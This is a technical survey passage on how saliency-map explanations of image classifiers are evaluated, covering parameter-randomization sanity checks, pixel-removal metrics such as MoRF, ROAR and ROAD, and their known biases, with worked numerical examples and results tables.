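Integrated gradients showed the same split as gradient times input, with a high absolute correlation and a signed correlation near zero. The reason is that the image doesn't change during the test. Here are five pixels with unrelated gradients from a trained and a randomized network:

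| Pixel value | Gradient, trained | Gradient, randomized | Product, trained | Product, randomized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 0.2 | −3 | 2 | −0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | 2 | −3 | 0.8 | −1.2 |
| 0.8 | −2 | 2 | −1.6 | 1.6 |
| 1.0 | 3 | 2 | 3.0 | 2.0 |

In both maps, the size of the product increases with the pixel's value, so the Spearman correlation between their absolute values is 1. With the signs included, it is 0.

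Adebayo and colleagues checked this explanation by multiplying the same image by two different random vectors in place of gradients. The image's structure dominated the products, especially when most of its pixels were zero. For example, suppose a fifth of an image's pixels are white strokes with the value 1 and the rest are 0. With two independent sets of random gradients, equally often positive and negative, the expected signed correlation is zero, but the absolute correlation is about 0.98 because all the background pixels tie for last place in both maps. The original experiment calibrated against pure noise, which misses this effect. For these methods and images, the absolute correlation can be close to 1 even if the gradient has changed completely.

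Integrated gradients does respond to the network. Binder and colleagues cite a reply by Sundararajan and Taly, who found that the method passes the cascading test if the maps keep their signs. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, also trace the similarity to the multiplication by the input, and add that conclusions about images don't carry over directly to text. Still, someone who looks only at absolute values sees mostly the photograph, and could mistake the map of a network trained on nonsense labels for a sensible one.

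Absolute correlations are still used. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports absolute Spearman and Pearson correlations for a new kind of transformer. The maps changed a lot, which is informative whether or not the correlations are absolute. High correlations would have been hard to interpret, because they could have come from an insensitive method or from the image dominating the maps.

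A linear model, f(x) = w·x, shows the same contrast. Its gradient map is w, so random weights give white noise. Integrated gradients gives (x − x′) × w, where x′ is the baseline, so random weights give a noisy copy of the image. The 2018 paper mistakenly has w/2 instead of w in this formula. The derivative is w at every point on the path, so its average is also w, and with w/2 the map would account for only half of the change in output. The mistake only halves every value, so it doesn't affect the argument.

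### How a random filter finds edges

Outlines can also survive when the method doesn't multiply by the image, as in the earlier toy network with one random filter, a ReLU and a sum. With a 3 by 3 filter, each pixel influences nine outputs, and its derivative is the sum of the weights that connect it to the active outputs.

If the nine random weights add up to 0.5, every output in a flat region equals the region's brightness times 0.5. This is positive, so all nine ReLUs are on and the derivative is 0.5, whether the region is a dark wall or a bright sky. If the weights add up to −0.5, all the ReLUs are off and the derivative is 0 in both regions. The map therefore shows detail only near edges, where some of the nine ReLUs can be on and others off.

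In this network, the gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation all act like edge detectors. Adebayo and colleagues tentatively suggest that deep networks behave similarly. Their Inception maps fit this idea. Mucsányi and colleagues point out that when the weights were randomized, SmoothGrad's map resembled the output of a noisy edge detector rather than pure noise.

### A bug in the Guided Backpropagation result

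The most quoted result of the 2018 paper, that Guided Backpropagation's maps don't change at all when the network is randomized, was partly caused by a bug in the original code. Sixt and colleagues got different maps when they repeated the test, and confirmed the bug. It had kept the maps of Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM identical even when the randomization reached the early layers.

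Guided Backpropagation still does badly after the correction. On VGG-16, its map did not change when the last layer was randomized, and it remained very similar after the randomization reached the convolutional layers. The correction overturns only the claim that the method is insensitive to the whole network. The map responds to the early filters but does not depend on the later layers, where the network distinguishes between classes. This fits the earlier finding by Nie and colleagues that the method partly reconstructs whatever passes through the early filters.

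Sixt and colleagues found that most methods whose backward passes converge to rank 1 fail this test, while DeepLIFT passes. With the positive-only rule, randomizing the last layer sometimes only flipped the map's sign, so they also compared the original map with the inverted one and reported the higher similarity.

### Tasks that make a method look insensitive

Two networks can also get similar maps because the same pixels matter to both. An MNIST image contains nothing except a digit. A trained network uses the digit, and a random network can hardly respond to anything else, so a faithful method might highlight the digit for both. ImageNet photographs, which usually show one centred object, could have the same effect. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, call this confounding. The task determines both what the trained network learns and which images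 the test uses, so a comparison on one task can't separate the method's behaviour from the task's. They propose to average the difference between the maps over several tasks that could have produced the same image:

Λ(x) = Σₜ (S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)) · Pr(T = t | X = x).

Here S is the saliency map, Mₜ is a network trained on task t, and M′ is a random network. The original test uses only the usual task for each dataset. Yona and Greenfeld designed others in which the important pixels are known and a random network should respond to more than those:

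- They deleted the bottom half of half the MNIST digits and trained a network to tell whole digits from cut ones.
- They added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to recognize the addition and another the digit, each with 99 per cent accuracy.
- They placed two small ImageNet photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a ResNet-18 to name the one from a particular group of classes. It reached about 77 per cent accuracy.

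On all three tasks, the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation produced clearly different maps for the trained and the random network. In the paired photographs, both methods highlighted only the espresso for the trained network but highlighted both halves of the picture for the random one.

The evidence consists of example maps, not similarity scores, but the examples would be hard to explain if Guided Backpropagation's maps did not depend on the network. They fit the corrected result of Sixt and colleagues, because Guided Backpropagation responds to early filters, and a network trained to detect rectangles probably has different early filters from one with random weights. The experiments don't show that changing only the last layers would change the map.

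The revised test is also very easy to pass, since a clear difference on a single artificial task usually moves the average away from zero. Yona and Greenfeld acknowledge this and fear that the check, done properly, is too weak to distinguish between existing methods. They would rather compare methods task by task.

### Why a noisy map scores well

The objection of Binder and colleagues to rankings based on this test rests partly on noise. Many papers treat a faster fall in similarity as a sign of a better method, but noise makes similarity fall too. For two patches A and B, SSIM is

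(2μ_A μ_B + C₁)/(μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) × (2σ_AB + C₂)/(σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂),

where μ is a mean, σ² a variance, σ_AB the covariance, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants. If the means are fixed and the covariance can't be negative, the expected value is lowest when the covariance is zero. Unrelated random maps therefore get the best possible score.

Suppose that randomizing a network changes the pattern in two methods' maps equally, so that the patterns before and after have a correlation of 0.8. The first method's maps contain only the pattern, so their correlation is also 0.8. The second method's maps also contain noise, which has three times the pattern's variance and is unrelated between the original and randomized networks. The noise quadruples the total variance but leaves the covariance unchanged, so the correlation drops to 0.2. The second method looks much more sensitive to the network only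 because its maps are noisier.

Gradients in deep ReLU networks behave statistically much like noise, which gives the gradient methods an advantage in these tests. The gradient should still pass, because it is the network's true derivative and depends on the weights. But that doesn't make its map more informative than a smoother one that also changes under randomization.

Passing the test is at most a necessary condition for a map to be correct. A map that doesn't change when the network starts using different pixels must be wrong, but a map of random noise would pass while explaining nothing. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) illustrates how little a pass can require. It compares the gradients of all the logits and sets pixels that lose this competition to zero. With this change, gradient times input and LRP both pass. The change may well improve the maps, but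 in a random network the winning logit at each pixel is presumably close to random too, so the deletions alone would make the maps differ from those of the trained network.

### What randomization leaves in place

Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should often keep some of its structure in the cascading test, because the layers below the randomized ones keep their trained weights. If those lower layers don't respond to a pixel, the layers above can't respond to it either, whatever their weights, so a faithful map must leave that pixel blank both before and after randomization. When Binder and colleagues randomized VGG-16 above its twelfth layer, LRP maps still left out the surface of a lake and the grass of a golf course, and highlighted the golf ball and the hole.

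Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose a group of activations makes a positive total contribution to a unit with random weights. By a theorem in the paper, an equal number of activations a tenth as large has only about a 3 per cent chance of matching that contribution. Regions that strongly activate the trained lower layers will therefore probably dominate the output of randomized upper layers too.

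Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, preserve even more. After Binder and colleagues randomized one late layer of a ResNet-34, the logits of the 1,000 classes still correlated strongly with the original ones. The LRP maps hardly changed, which was correct because the network's output hardly changed either. A method that drew a completely new map would have scored better on the sanity check, even though the map would have been wrong.

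Binder and colleagues still accept that maps should depend on the weights. They recommend using the similarity score only to decide whether randomization changes a method's map, not to choose between two methods whose maps both change.

### Smoothing, reversing and counting

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to repair the test in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by changing the order, the noise and the similarity measure. They also scaled maps by their root mean square, because a map's minimum and maximum vary almost arbitrarily between methods. Two of the four authors also worked on the previous critique, so the papers aren't independent.

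Reversing the order, so that randomization starts next to the image, has the largest effect. SSIM drops faster for every method and the gaps between methods shrink, even though the accuracy of VGG-16 and ResNet-18 on ImageNet drops to chance as soon as a single layer is random, whether it is the first or the last. The positive-only rule and Guided Backpropagation, which hardly respond to randomization from the top, respond clearly to the reversed order. This again suggests that they depend on the early layers.

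*Smooth MPRT* (model parameter randomization test) reduces noise by averaging each method's maps over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing them. The gradient and SmoothGrad then score much worse, while the positive-only rule and Guided Backpropagation hardly change, as expected from the noise argument. But the largest gap between methods only shrinks from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so the noise that this averaging removes explains only a small part of the differences. The procedure also needs at least 50 times as many maps and makes the plain gradient harder to distinguish from SmoothGrad.

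*Efficient MPRT* scores the relative increase in a map's entropy when all the weights are randomized, instead of comparing the maps directly. It sorts each map's values into 100 bins and computes the entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of pixels in bin i. For example, with four bins, a map that has 70 per cent of its pixels in one bin and 10 per cent in each of the others has an entropy of 0.94. If the randomized network's map fills the bins evenly, its entropy is 1.39, and the score is 0.47.

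This prevents noise that was there from the start from raising the score, but it discards pixel positions. If randomization moved a highlight from a bird to a branch without changing the distribution of values, the score would be zero, so a low score doesn't show that a method ignores the network.

The repaired test ranks methods very differently from the original. Guided Backpropagation, for example, moves above the gradient and SmoothGrad. No method ranks first on all four combinations of network and dataset. In some settings, the maps of random numbers that Hedström and colleagues included as a control score slightly better than LRP's ε-rule, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad. Hedström and colleagues report that both repairs are generally more reliable than the original when they test the metrics themselves, but a test that can place random numbers above Grad-CAM still can't be relied on to rank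 methods.

If any change in the maps counts as a pass, every method passes the randomization test, including Guided Backpropagation and the positive-only rule, whose maps barely differ between classes. A method can therefore pass the test and still be useless for finding out why a network predicted one class rather than another.

### Changing the class instead of the network

A check for that purpose can keep the network intact and change the class being explained. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, compare a method's maps for the network's two most probable classes. They measure the overlap between the top 5 per cent of pixels in each map. Unrelated sets would overlap by about 5 per cent. A method passes if the median overlap is significantly below 50 per cent in a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which assesses whether values tend to lie below a given number.

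They sampled 1,000 ImageNet validation images per network and kept those that the network classified correctly. The last column repeats the test on the same DenseNet with a different layer:

| Method | ConvNeXt-Large | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 | DenseNet-201, last convolution | DenseNet-201, last normalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Ablation-CAM | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes | Fails |
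| LayerCAM | Passes | Fails | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Grad-CAM++ | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Score-CAM | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| CASE | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

A large overlap between the maps for the two most probable classes can be correct. When a photograph shows one bird, those classes are often two species, and the evidence for both may well be in the same place. Grad-CAM's maps clearly separated cats from dogs, but in photographs that contained both animals. Similar maps for a trained and a random network can also be correct on MNIST.

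The coarse grid also increases the overlap. Five per cent of a 224 by 224 image is about 2,500 pixels, and each value in ResNet-50's 7 by 7 grid covers 1,024 pixels. The test therefore compares areas of about two and a half grid squares, and two maps that peak at the same grid position will share much of that area.

DenseNet's last convolution outputs only 32 feature maps, which the network joins to 1,888 others before the final pooling. A saliency map made from those 32 omits most of what the classifier uses. Williamson and colleagues attribute the good results at this layer to sparse, selective features, because fewer than 20 of its channels are active on average, but this omission is a simpler explanation. Saliency maps at the normalization layer, which use all 1,920 feature maps, are the fairer test, and only Score-CAM and CASE pass there.

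CASE itself is a variant of Grad-CAM. It finds the three classes that the network most often confuses with the target, averages their gradients at the chosen layer, and subtracts the part of the target's gradient that points in the same direction. If γ is the target's gradient and γ̄ the average, what remains is

γ − (⟨γ, γ̄⟩ / ‖γ̄‖²) γ̄.

CASE removes the features that similar classes share, so it is almost bound to do well on a test that penalizes shared features. Like the contrastive versions of LRP, it shows why the network scored one class higher than its rivals. If a beak is equally good evidence for two species, CASE will tend to hide the beak, even though the network used it.

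### Randomized networks as a null hypothesis

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found apparent activity in a dead salmon. The activity disappeared when the researchers corrected for the large number of statistical comparisons. The 2025 paper argues that interpretability has a deeper problem, because several explanations often fit the same record of a network's computations. It proposes that researchers treat any claim about how a network works as a statistical and causal inference.

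Randomized networks can serve as a null hypothesis for testing a specific claim about the trained network, instead of the saliency method in general. Suppose a map puts 60 per cent of its total on a bird, and someone concludes that the network recognizes birds by their bodies. To test this, one could draw maps for the same image from 100 networks with different random weights. If their shares range from 30 to 65 per cent, the 60 per cent is weak evidence, because the bird's outline and position in the picture could have produced it. If none exceeds 35 per cent, chance is no longer a good explanation, and training has made a difference. Even then, the result wouldn't show that the network relied on the body, because the map could highlight the body for its texture, its outline or its contrast with the sky.

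## Metrics that remove pixels

Unlike randomization tests, which change the network, removal metrics change the image. They are based on the assumption that if a map correctly identifies the pixels that matter, removing those pixels will change the classifier's output most. Each map gets a score, so papers often use these metrics to rank methods. But a classifier can't process an image with missing pixels, so something has to replace them, and the replacement also affects the score.

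### Curves and areas

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, removed small regions of an image one after another and recorded the classifier's output after each step. They removed the regions from the highest ranked on the map to the lowest (most relevant first, or MoRF). The reverse order is called least relevant first (LeRF). A good map makes the output fall quickly under MoRF and slowly under LeRF.

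For example, a classifier that adds contributions of 4, 3, 2 and 1 from four pixels outputs 10. The area under each curve is the sum of the averages of each pair of neighbouring outputs, so the first MoRF area below is 8 + 4.5 + 2 + 0.5 = 15.

| Order in the map | MoRF outputs | MoRF area | LeRF outputs | LeRF area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10, 6, 3, 1, 0 | 15 | 10, 9, 7, 4, 0 | 25 |
| Top two pixels swapped | 10, 7, 3, 1, 0 | 16 | 10, 9, 7, 3, 0 | 24 |
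| Reversed | 10, 9, 7, 4, 0 | 25 | 10, 6, 3, 1, 0 | 15 |

Samek and colleagues summarize the MoRF curve by the area over it, called AOPC (area over the perturbation curve). This is the average fall in the output over all steps:

AOPC = 1/(L + 1) × Σₖ (f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)),

where f is the output, x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k removals and L is the number of removals. They then average over all images. The correct order has an AOPC of (0 + 4 + 7 + 9 + 10)/5 = 6, and the order with the swap has 5.8. A high AOPC is good under MoRF and bad under LeRF.

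In this example, the MoRF and LeRF areas always add up to 40, because the pixels that remain after some LeRF removals are the ones that MoRF would have removed first. Both metrics therefore rank any two maps the same way. On a real network the rankings can differ, because pixels interact and the replacement values themselves affect the output.

MoRF and LeRF can also disagree because the removal stops early. Samek and colleagues replaced 100 regions of 9 by 9 pixels, 15.7 per cent of the image, with random colours. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022) also stops at 15 per cent, because removing more pixels makes images less like real ones. A short MoRF curve tests only the top of the ranking, and a short LeRF curve tests only the bottom. After one removal in the example, MoRF gives 6 for the correct order and 7 for the swapped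 one, but LeRF gives 9 for both.

### Deletion and insertion

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) popularized two versions of these curves, deletion and insertion. Deletion is MoRF with the probability of the predicted class as the output, and a smaller area under the curve is better. Insertion starts from an image without detail and restores the most relevant pixels first, so a larger area is better. Restoring the k most relevant pixels produces the same image as removing all the others, so insertion is LeRF run backwards if both use the same replacement for missing pixels. In the four-pixel example, insertion gives 0, 4, 7, 9 and 10, with an area of 25.

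Petsiuk and colleagues replaced missing pixels differently in the two metrics. For deletion, they set pixels to a constant value rather than blurring them, because a good classifier can fill in the details of a small blurred region from its surroundings. For insertion, they started from a heavily blurred image, because on a plain canvas the classifier might mistake an oval region of restored pixels for a balloon, whatever the pixels show.

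Deletion and insertion also favour different kinds of map. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) points out that deletion starts from the real image and favours maps that pick out a few decisive regions. Insertion starts far from any real image, so it favours more spread-out maps, which add secondary evidence sooner.

A score's name doesn't reliably show whether higher or lower is better. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) reports a "deletion" score for which higher is better, because it removes the least relevant pixels first, which most other papers would call LeRF.

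### Average drop, increase and infidelity

The Grad-CAM++ paper introduced average drop and increase, which need only one altered image per map. Both metrics multiply the image by the map, scaled from 0 to 1, which darkens pixels where the map's values are low. If the class's probability is Y for the original image and O for the altered one, the drop is max(0, Y − O)/Y. Average drop is the mean drop over all images, and increase is the percentage of images for which O is higher than Y.

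Suppose the probability falls from 0.8 to 0.6 for one image and rises from 0.5 to 0.7 for another. The drops are 25 and 0 per cent, so the average drop is 12.5 per cent. The increase is 50 per cent because the probability rose for one of the two images. A map with the value 1 everywhere leaves the image unchanged, so it gets a perfect average drop of zero even though it doesn't show which pixels matter.

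Infidelity, which Gevaert and colleagues credit to Yeh and colleagues (2019), tests a map's values as well as their order. It applies random changes to the image, uses the map to predict how much each change will lower the output, and averages the squared errors. If the four pixels in the example all have the value 1, the predicted fall from removing the first and third pixels under the swapped map (3, 4, 2, 1) is 3 + 2 = 5. The true fall is 6, so the squared error is 1. Unlike the Sensitivity-n score, infidelity changes if all of a map's values double.

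| Metric | What happens to the image | Good score |
|---|---|---|
| MoRF area, deletion | Most relevant pixels go first | Low |
| AOPC under MoRF | Most relevant pixels go first | High |
| LeRF area | Least relevant pixels go first | High |
| Insertion | Most relevant pixels return first | High |
| Average drop | Pixels with low values go dark | Low |
| Increase | Pixels with low values go dark | High |
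| Infidelity | Random changes | Low |

### Holes the network has never seen

The main objection to all these metrics is that a picture with holes is unlike anything in the training data. The output may fall because of the holes themselves rather than the loss of the content that was there. This missing-pixel bias would do little harm if it affected all maps equally, but it can depend on the shape of the holes.

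Suppose the four pixels are in a row, in the order 4, 3, 2, 1, and every border between a removed pixel and a remaining one lowers the output by another 2. The correct map first removes the pixel at the end of the row, which creates one border, and its MoRF outputs are 10, 4, 1, −1 and 0. The map with the top two pixels swapped first removes a pixel inside the row, which creates two borders, and its outputs are 10, 3, 1, −1 and 0. The areas under the curves are 9 and 8, so the wrong map scores better, because a smaller area is better under MoRF.

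Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large the bias can be. When they replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the mean colour, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.7 to 0.5 per cent. A new ResNet-50 trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.5 per cent. Most of the information needed for classification was therefore still in the pictures, but the original network couldn't use it.

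### Retraining: ROAR

Their remedy is ROAR (remove and retrain), which works as follows:

1. Compute a saliency map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-ranked 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of pixels with the mean colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the damaged training images and measure its accuracy on the damaged test images.
4. Repeat the training five times and average the accuracies.

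The lower the accuracy, the better the method. Hooker and colleagues compared the methods with two controls that ignore the network, a random ranking and a Sobel filter, which detects edges. They also tested two relatives of SmoothGrad. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the gradients of the noisy copies before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance. The results for ImageNet include these accuracies, in per cent:

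| Ranking | 10% removed | 50% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 72.7 | 69.1 | 63.5 |
| Sobel filter | 72.9 | 71.6 | 65.9 |
| Plain gradient | 72.9 | 71.0 | 66.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 73.2 | 72.0 | 68.2 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 72.3 | 71.2 | 70.4 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared (gradient) | 69.4 | 41.6 | 11.1 |
| VarGrad (gradient) | 69.2 | 39.2 | 10.4 |

The plain gradient, integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better than random, with similar results on photographs of birds and food. Hooker and colleagues state that this holds at every removal level, but in their figures Guided Backpropagation slightly beats random on all three datasets when 10 per cent of pixels are removed. Ordinary SmoothGrad didn't improve the plain gradient either. On the bird photographs, a network trained without the 90 per cent of pixels that SmoothGrad ranked highest still reached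 65.0 per cent accuracy, close to the 66.7 per cent for unaltered images.

The signs of the values probably explain part of the poor result. Hooker and colleagues ranked signed values, so they removed the pixels with the most negative values last, though these may matter as much to the network as the most positive ones. When they squared the values first, which gives the same order as absolute values, all three methods did slightly better than random. The poor result therefore applies to signed maps, whereas many users of gradient maps take absolute values.

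Squaring alone doesn't explain the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. The two are closely related, because variance is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, and the mean gradient over noisy copies is often small. Hooker and colleagues noticed that both methods seemed to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels scattered over the image.

### What retraining measures

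Retraining has its own drawback, because it tests a different network from the one that produced the maps. If two regions carry the same information and the original network uses only one, a faithful map will highlight only that one. When that region is removed, the new network can learn to use the other, so accuracy stays high and the faithful map scores poorly. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until all the redundant copies are removed. They recommend looking for a sudden drop when a larger share of pixels is removed.

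Gevaert and colleagues excluded ROAR from their benchmark because, they argue, it measures which pixels are informative in the data, whereas saliency methods are meant to show which pixels matter to one particular model. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) note in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* that ROAR also can't score an individual map.

Hooker and colleagues defended retraining with an artificial dataset of 16 features that share a common source of noise. Only four of the features are related to the label. When they removed the 12 unrelated features first, the original linear model's accuracy fell quickly. With retraining, accuracy didn't fall until they began removing the four informative features. They interpreted the early fall as an error of the test without retraining.

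However, the original least-squares model also depended on the twelve unrelated features, giving them weight because they helped cancel the shared noise. The retrained model could cancel the noise with the remaining features, so ROAR correctly identified which features were informative about the label but missed what the original model had used.

### A hole can give away the class

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found another problem with retraining. If a map outlines the object well, removing its highest-scoring pixels leaves an object-shaped hole, and the retrained network can learn to recognize the class from that hole.

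They describe the effect with mutual information, which measures in bits how much one variable reveals about another. Let C be the class, M the mask that marks the removed pixels, and x′ the image after the replacement. Then

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′).

The left side limits the accuracy that retraining can reach. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixel values, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information in the shape of the hole. The third is the information the mask would add once the masked image is known, and it is zero if the hole is plainly visible.

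Suppose there are two equally common classes, with the object on the left in one and on the right in the other, and a perfect map marks exactly the object for removal. If the remaining pixels contain no information about the class, the first term is 0. The second term is 1 bit because the position of the hole identifies the class. If the hole is visible, the third term is 0 and the total is 1 bit, which is enough for perfect accuracy, so the perfect map gets the worst possible MoRF score. If the replacement hides the hole completely, the third term is 1 bit and the total is 0, the correct value for a perfect map.

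To see how much masks reveal, Rong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to classify images from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, using only the masks and no pixel values. With masks from a smoothed version of integrated gradients, accuracy reached almost 80 per cent, compared with about 85 per cent for the full images.

This leak can also explain contradictory rankings. It raises the retrained network's accuracy whether the most relevant pixels are removed first (MoRF) or the least relevant (LeRF), but higher accuracy worsens a method's score under MoRF and improves it under LeRF. When removed pixels were replaced with a constant value, smoothed integrated gradients ranked last of four related methods under MoRF and first under LeRF.

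### Filling holes from their surroundings: ROAD

Rong and colleagues therefore proposed noisy linear imputation, a replacement that is harder to detect. It sets each removed pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for each of the four diagonal ones. If the direct neighbours are 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6 and the diagonal ones are all 0.6, the new value is 3.0/6 + 2.4/12 = 0.7. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, the averages depend on one another, so software solves all the equations together. The method also adds a little random noise to keep a network from recognizing exact averages.

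Their test, ROAD (remove and debias), uses this imputation and doesn't retrain the classifier. Evaluating one method on CIFAR-10 took 33 seconds with ROAD and 3,903 seconds with ROAR.

They ranked eight methods, all based on integrated gradients or Guided Backpropagation, and computed Spearman correlations between the rankings. They repeated the experiment on Food-101, a dataset of larger photographs, and reported those results in an appendix:

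| Rankings compared | CIFAR-10, constant | CIFAR-10, imputed | Food-101, constant | Food-101, imputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoRF and LeRF, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 | −0.26 | 0.26 |
| MoRF and LeRF, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.32 | −0.03 |
| With and without retraining, MoRF | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| With and without retraining, LeRF | 0.09 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Imputation makes the rankings with and without retraining similar on both datasets, which supports skipping the retraining. The agreement between MoRF and LeRF is much less reliable. On Food-101, ROAD's two orders produced unrelated rankings, and replacing pixels with a constant gave better agreement. Rong and colleagues explain that the methods' curves were often very close on this dataset, so small differences could change the ranking. *H-Sets* (2026) nevertheless uses only MoRF, on the grounds that both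 orders gave the same results in the original ROAD paper.

The results for a third replacement also raise doubts about why imputation helped. Rong and colleagues trained a generative network to fill in the missing pixels, which made the holes even harder to detect. Yet on CIFAR-10 the correlation between MoRF and LeRF was only 0.32 with retraining and −0.07 without. If visible holes were the main cause of the disagreement, this replacement should have worked best. They point to its side effects, such as new patterns on a dog's body and artefacts when most of the image was missing.

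### Blurred maps score better

Hiding the holes doesn't remove the influence of their shape. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared two random rankings on CUB-200, a dataset of bird photographs. One removed scattered pixels and the other removed a single rectangle. Neither knew anything about the network, but the accuracies after retraining were very different:

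| Share removed | Scattered pixels | One rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

A network can predict a scattered missing pixel from its neighbours, but a large rectangle may cover a bird's entire head. Under ROAR, a random rectangle therefore scores as a much better explanation than random pixels. When 90 per cent of pixels are removed this way, accuracy is in the same range as for the best methods in the ImageNet experiment, although the datasets differ.

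Song and colleagues then blurred real saliency maps with a Gaussian filter, without using the image or the network. The blurred map got a better ROAR score than the original in 76 of 81 comparisons across datasets, methods and removal levels, and a better ROAD score in 78 of 81. Grad-CAM's maps, which are already smooth, showed no clear improvement. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already reported that smoothing one method's maps brought its ROAR result level with Grad-CAM's.

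Blurring a map can't add information about the network, according to the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. Song and colleagues conclude that a better ROAR score doesn't prove that a map contains more information about the network. They construct an extreme case with two pixels, where the label equals the first. The original map marks the first or second pixel depending on the model. A processed version always marks the first, so it contains no information about the model, but its score is better because removing that pixel always removes the information about the label.

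Some improvements from blurring may be deserved despite the theorem. Averaging noisy measurements can give a better estimate without adding information, and a blurred gradient map may likewise show more accurately which region matters. The random rectangles are stronger evidence of a bias, because there was no estimate to improve. Song and colleagues recommend reporting ROAR scores together with the maps' total variation, which is the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels. Total variation alone explained 82 to 95 per cent of the variation in accuracy between methods.

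### Replacing a pixel is not removing it

In *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2024) raise the more basic objection that imputed values are not guaranteed to be neutral. They also report that ROAD does no better than simple baselines on a wider range of networks and datasets.

Replacement pixels that blend in better are likely to restore more of the original information. Suppose a classifier recognizes aeroplanes partly by the blue sky. A faithful map marks some sky, and imputation replaces it with almost the same blue from the surrounding pixels. The output hardly changes, so the map scores lower even though it is correct. A black patch would remove the blue but add a black shape.

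Papers from 2026 still handle this trade-off in different ways:

- *What Pixels Are Enough?* uses the mean colour for its main removal test and adds ROAD in both orders.
- *FRInGe* (2026) uses a blurred copy of the image for both insertion and deletion, although Petsiuk and colleagues had advised against blurring for deletion. The blur averages over a window about a tenth as wide as the image, which is 23 pixels for an image of 224 by 224.
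- *Learn to Rank* (2026) averages its scores over black, mean-coloured and blurred replacements. This makes the result less dependent on any one of them, but the average doesn't reveal whether the three agree.

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) directly tested the effect of the replacement, using a vision transformer rather than a convolutional network. The model classified breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant, with 57 per cent accuracy on 116 test samples. Three of the replacements were intensities: a black and a white far outside the normal range, and the lowest intensity in each image. The fourth, attention masking, blocks a patch from the transformer's calculations, so it needs no replacement value.

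These are some of the deletion areas, where lower is better. Gradient Attention Rollout, a method for transformers, combines attention weights across layers and uses gradients to relate them to a class.

| Method | Black | Lowest intensity | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
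| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

Gradient Attention Rollout ranks first when removed pixels are replaced with black, and Grad-CAM ranks first when they are replaced with white or the lowest intensity. The two methods tie when attention masking is used. Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the ranking depends strongly on the replacement, but the evidence for these two methods is weak because their confidence intervals overlap with every replacement.

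The choice of what replaces the removed pixels has a much clearer effect on whether the test can distinguish a method from chance. HiResCAM scores slightly worse than a random order when patches are replaced with black, but far better when attention masking is used. Black patches seem to do so much damage anywhere in the image that the choice of patches hardly matters.

Poolpol and colleagues recommend attention masking, which lets a transformer leave a patch out. Convolutional networks have no direct equivalent, because a convolution multiplies its weights by whatever number is at each position.

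## Metrics that use known object locations

Location metrics compare the saliency map with a box or outline that a person has drawn around the object. Unlike removal metrics, which have to replace the missing pixels, they use the original image. They also need no retraining, so they take little compute. But the outline shows where a person would look, so a good score is primarily evidence that the map is plausible. It is evidence of faithfulness only if the network also relied on that region.

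### Pointing game, energy and overlap

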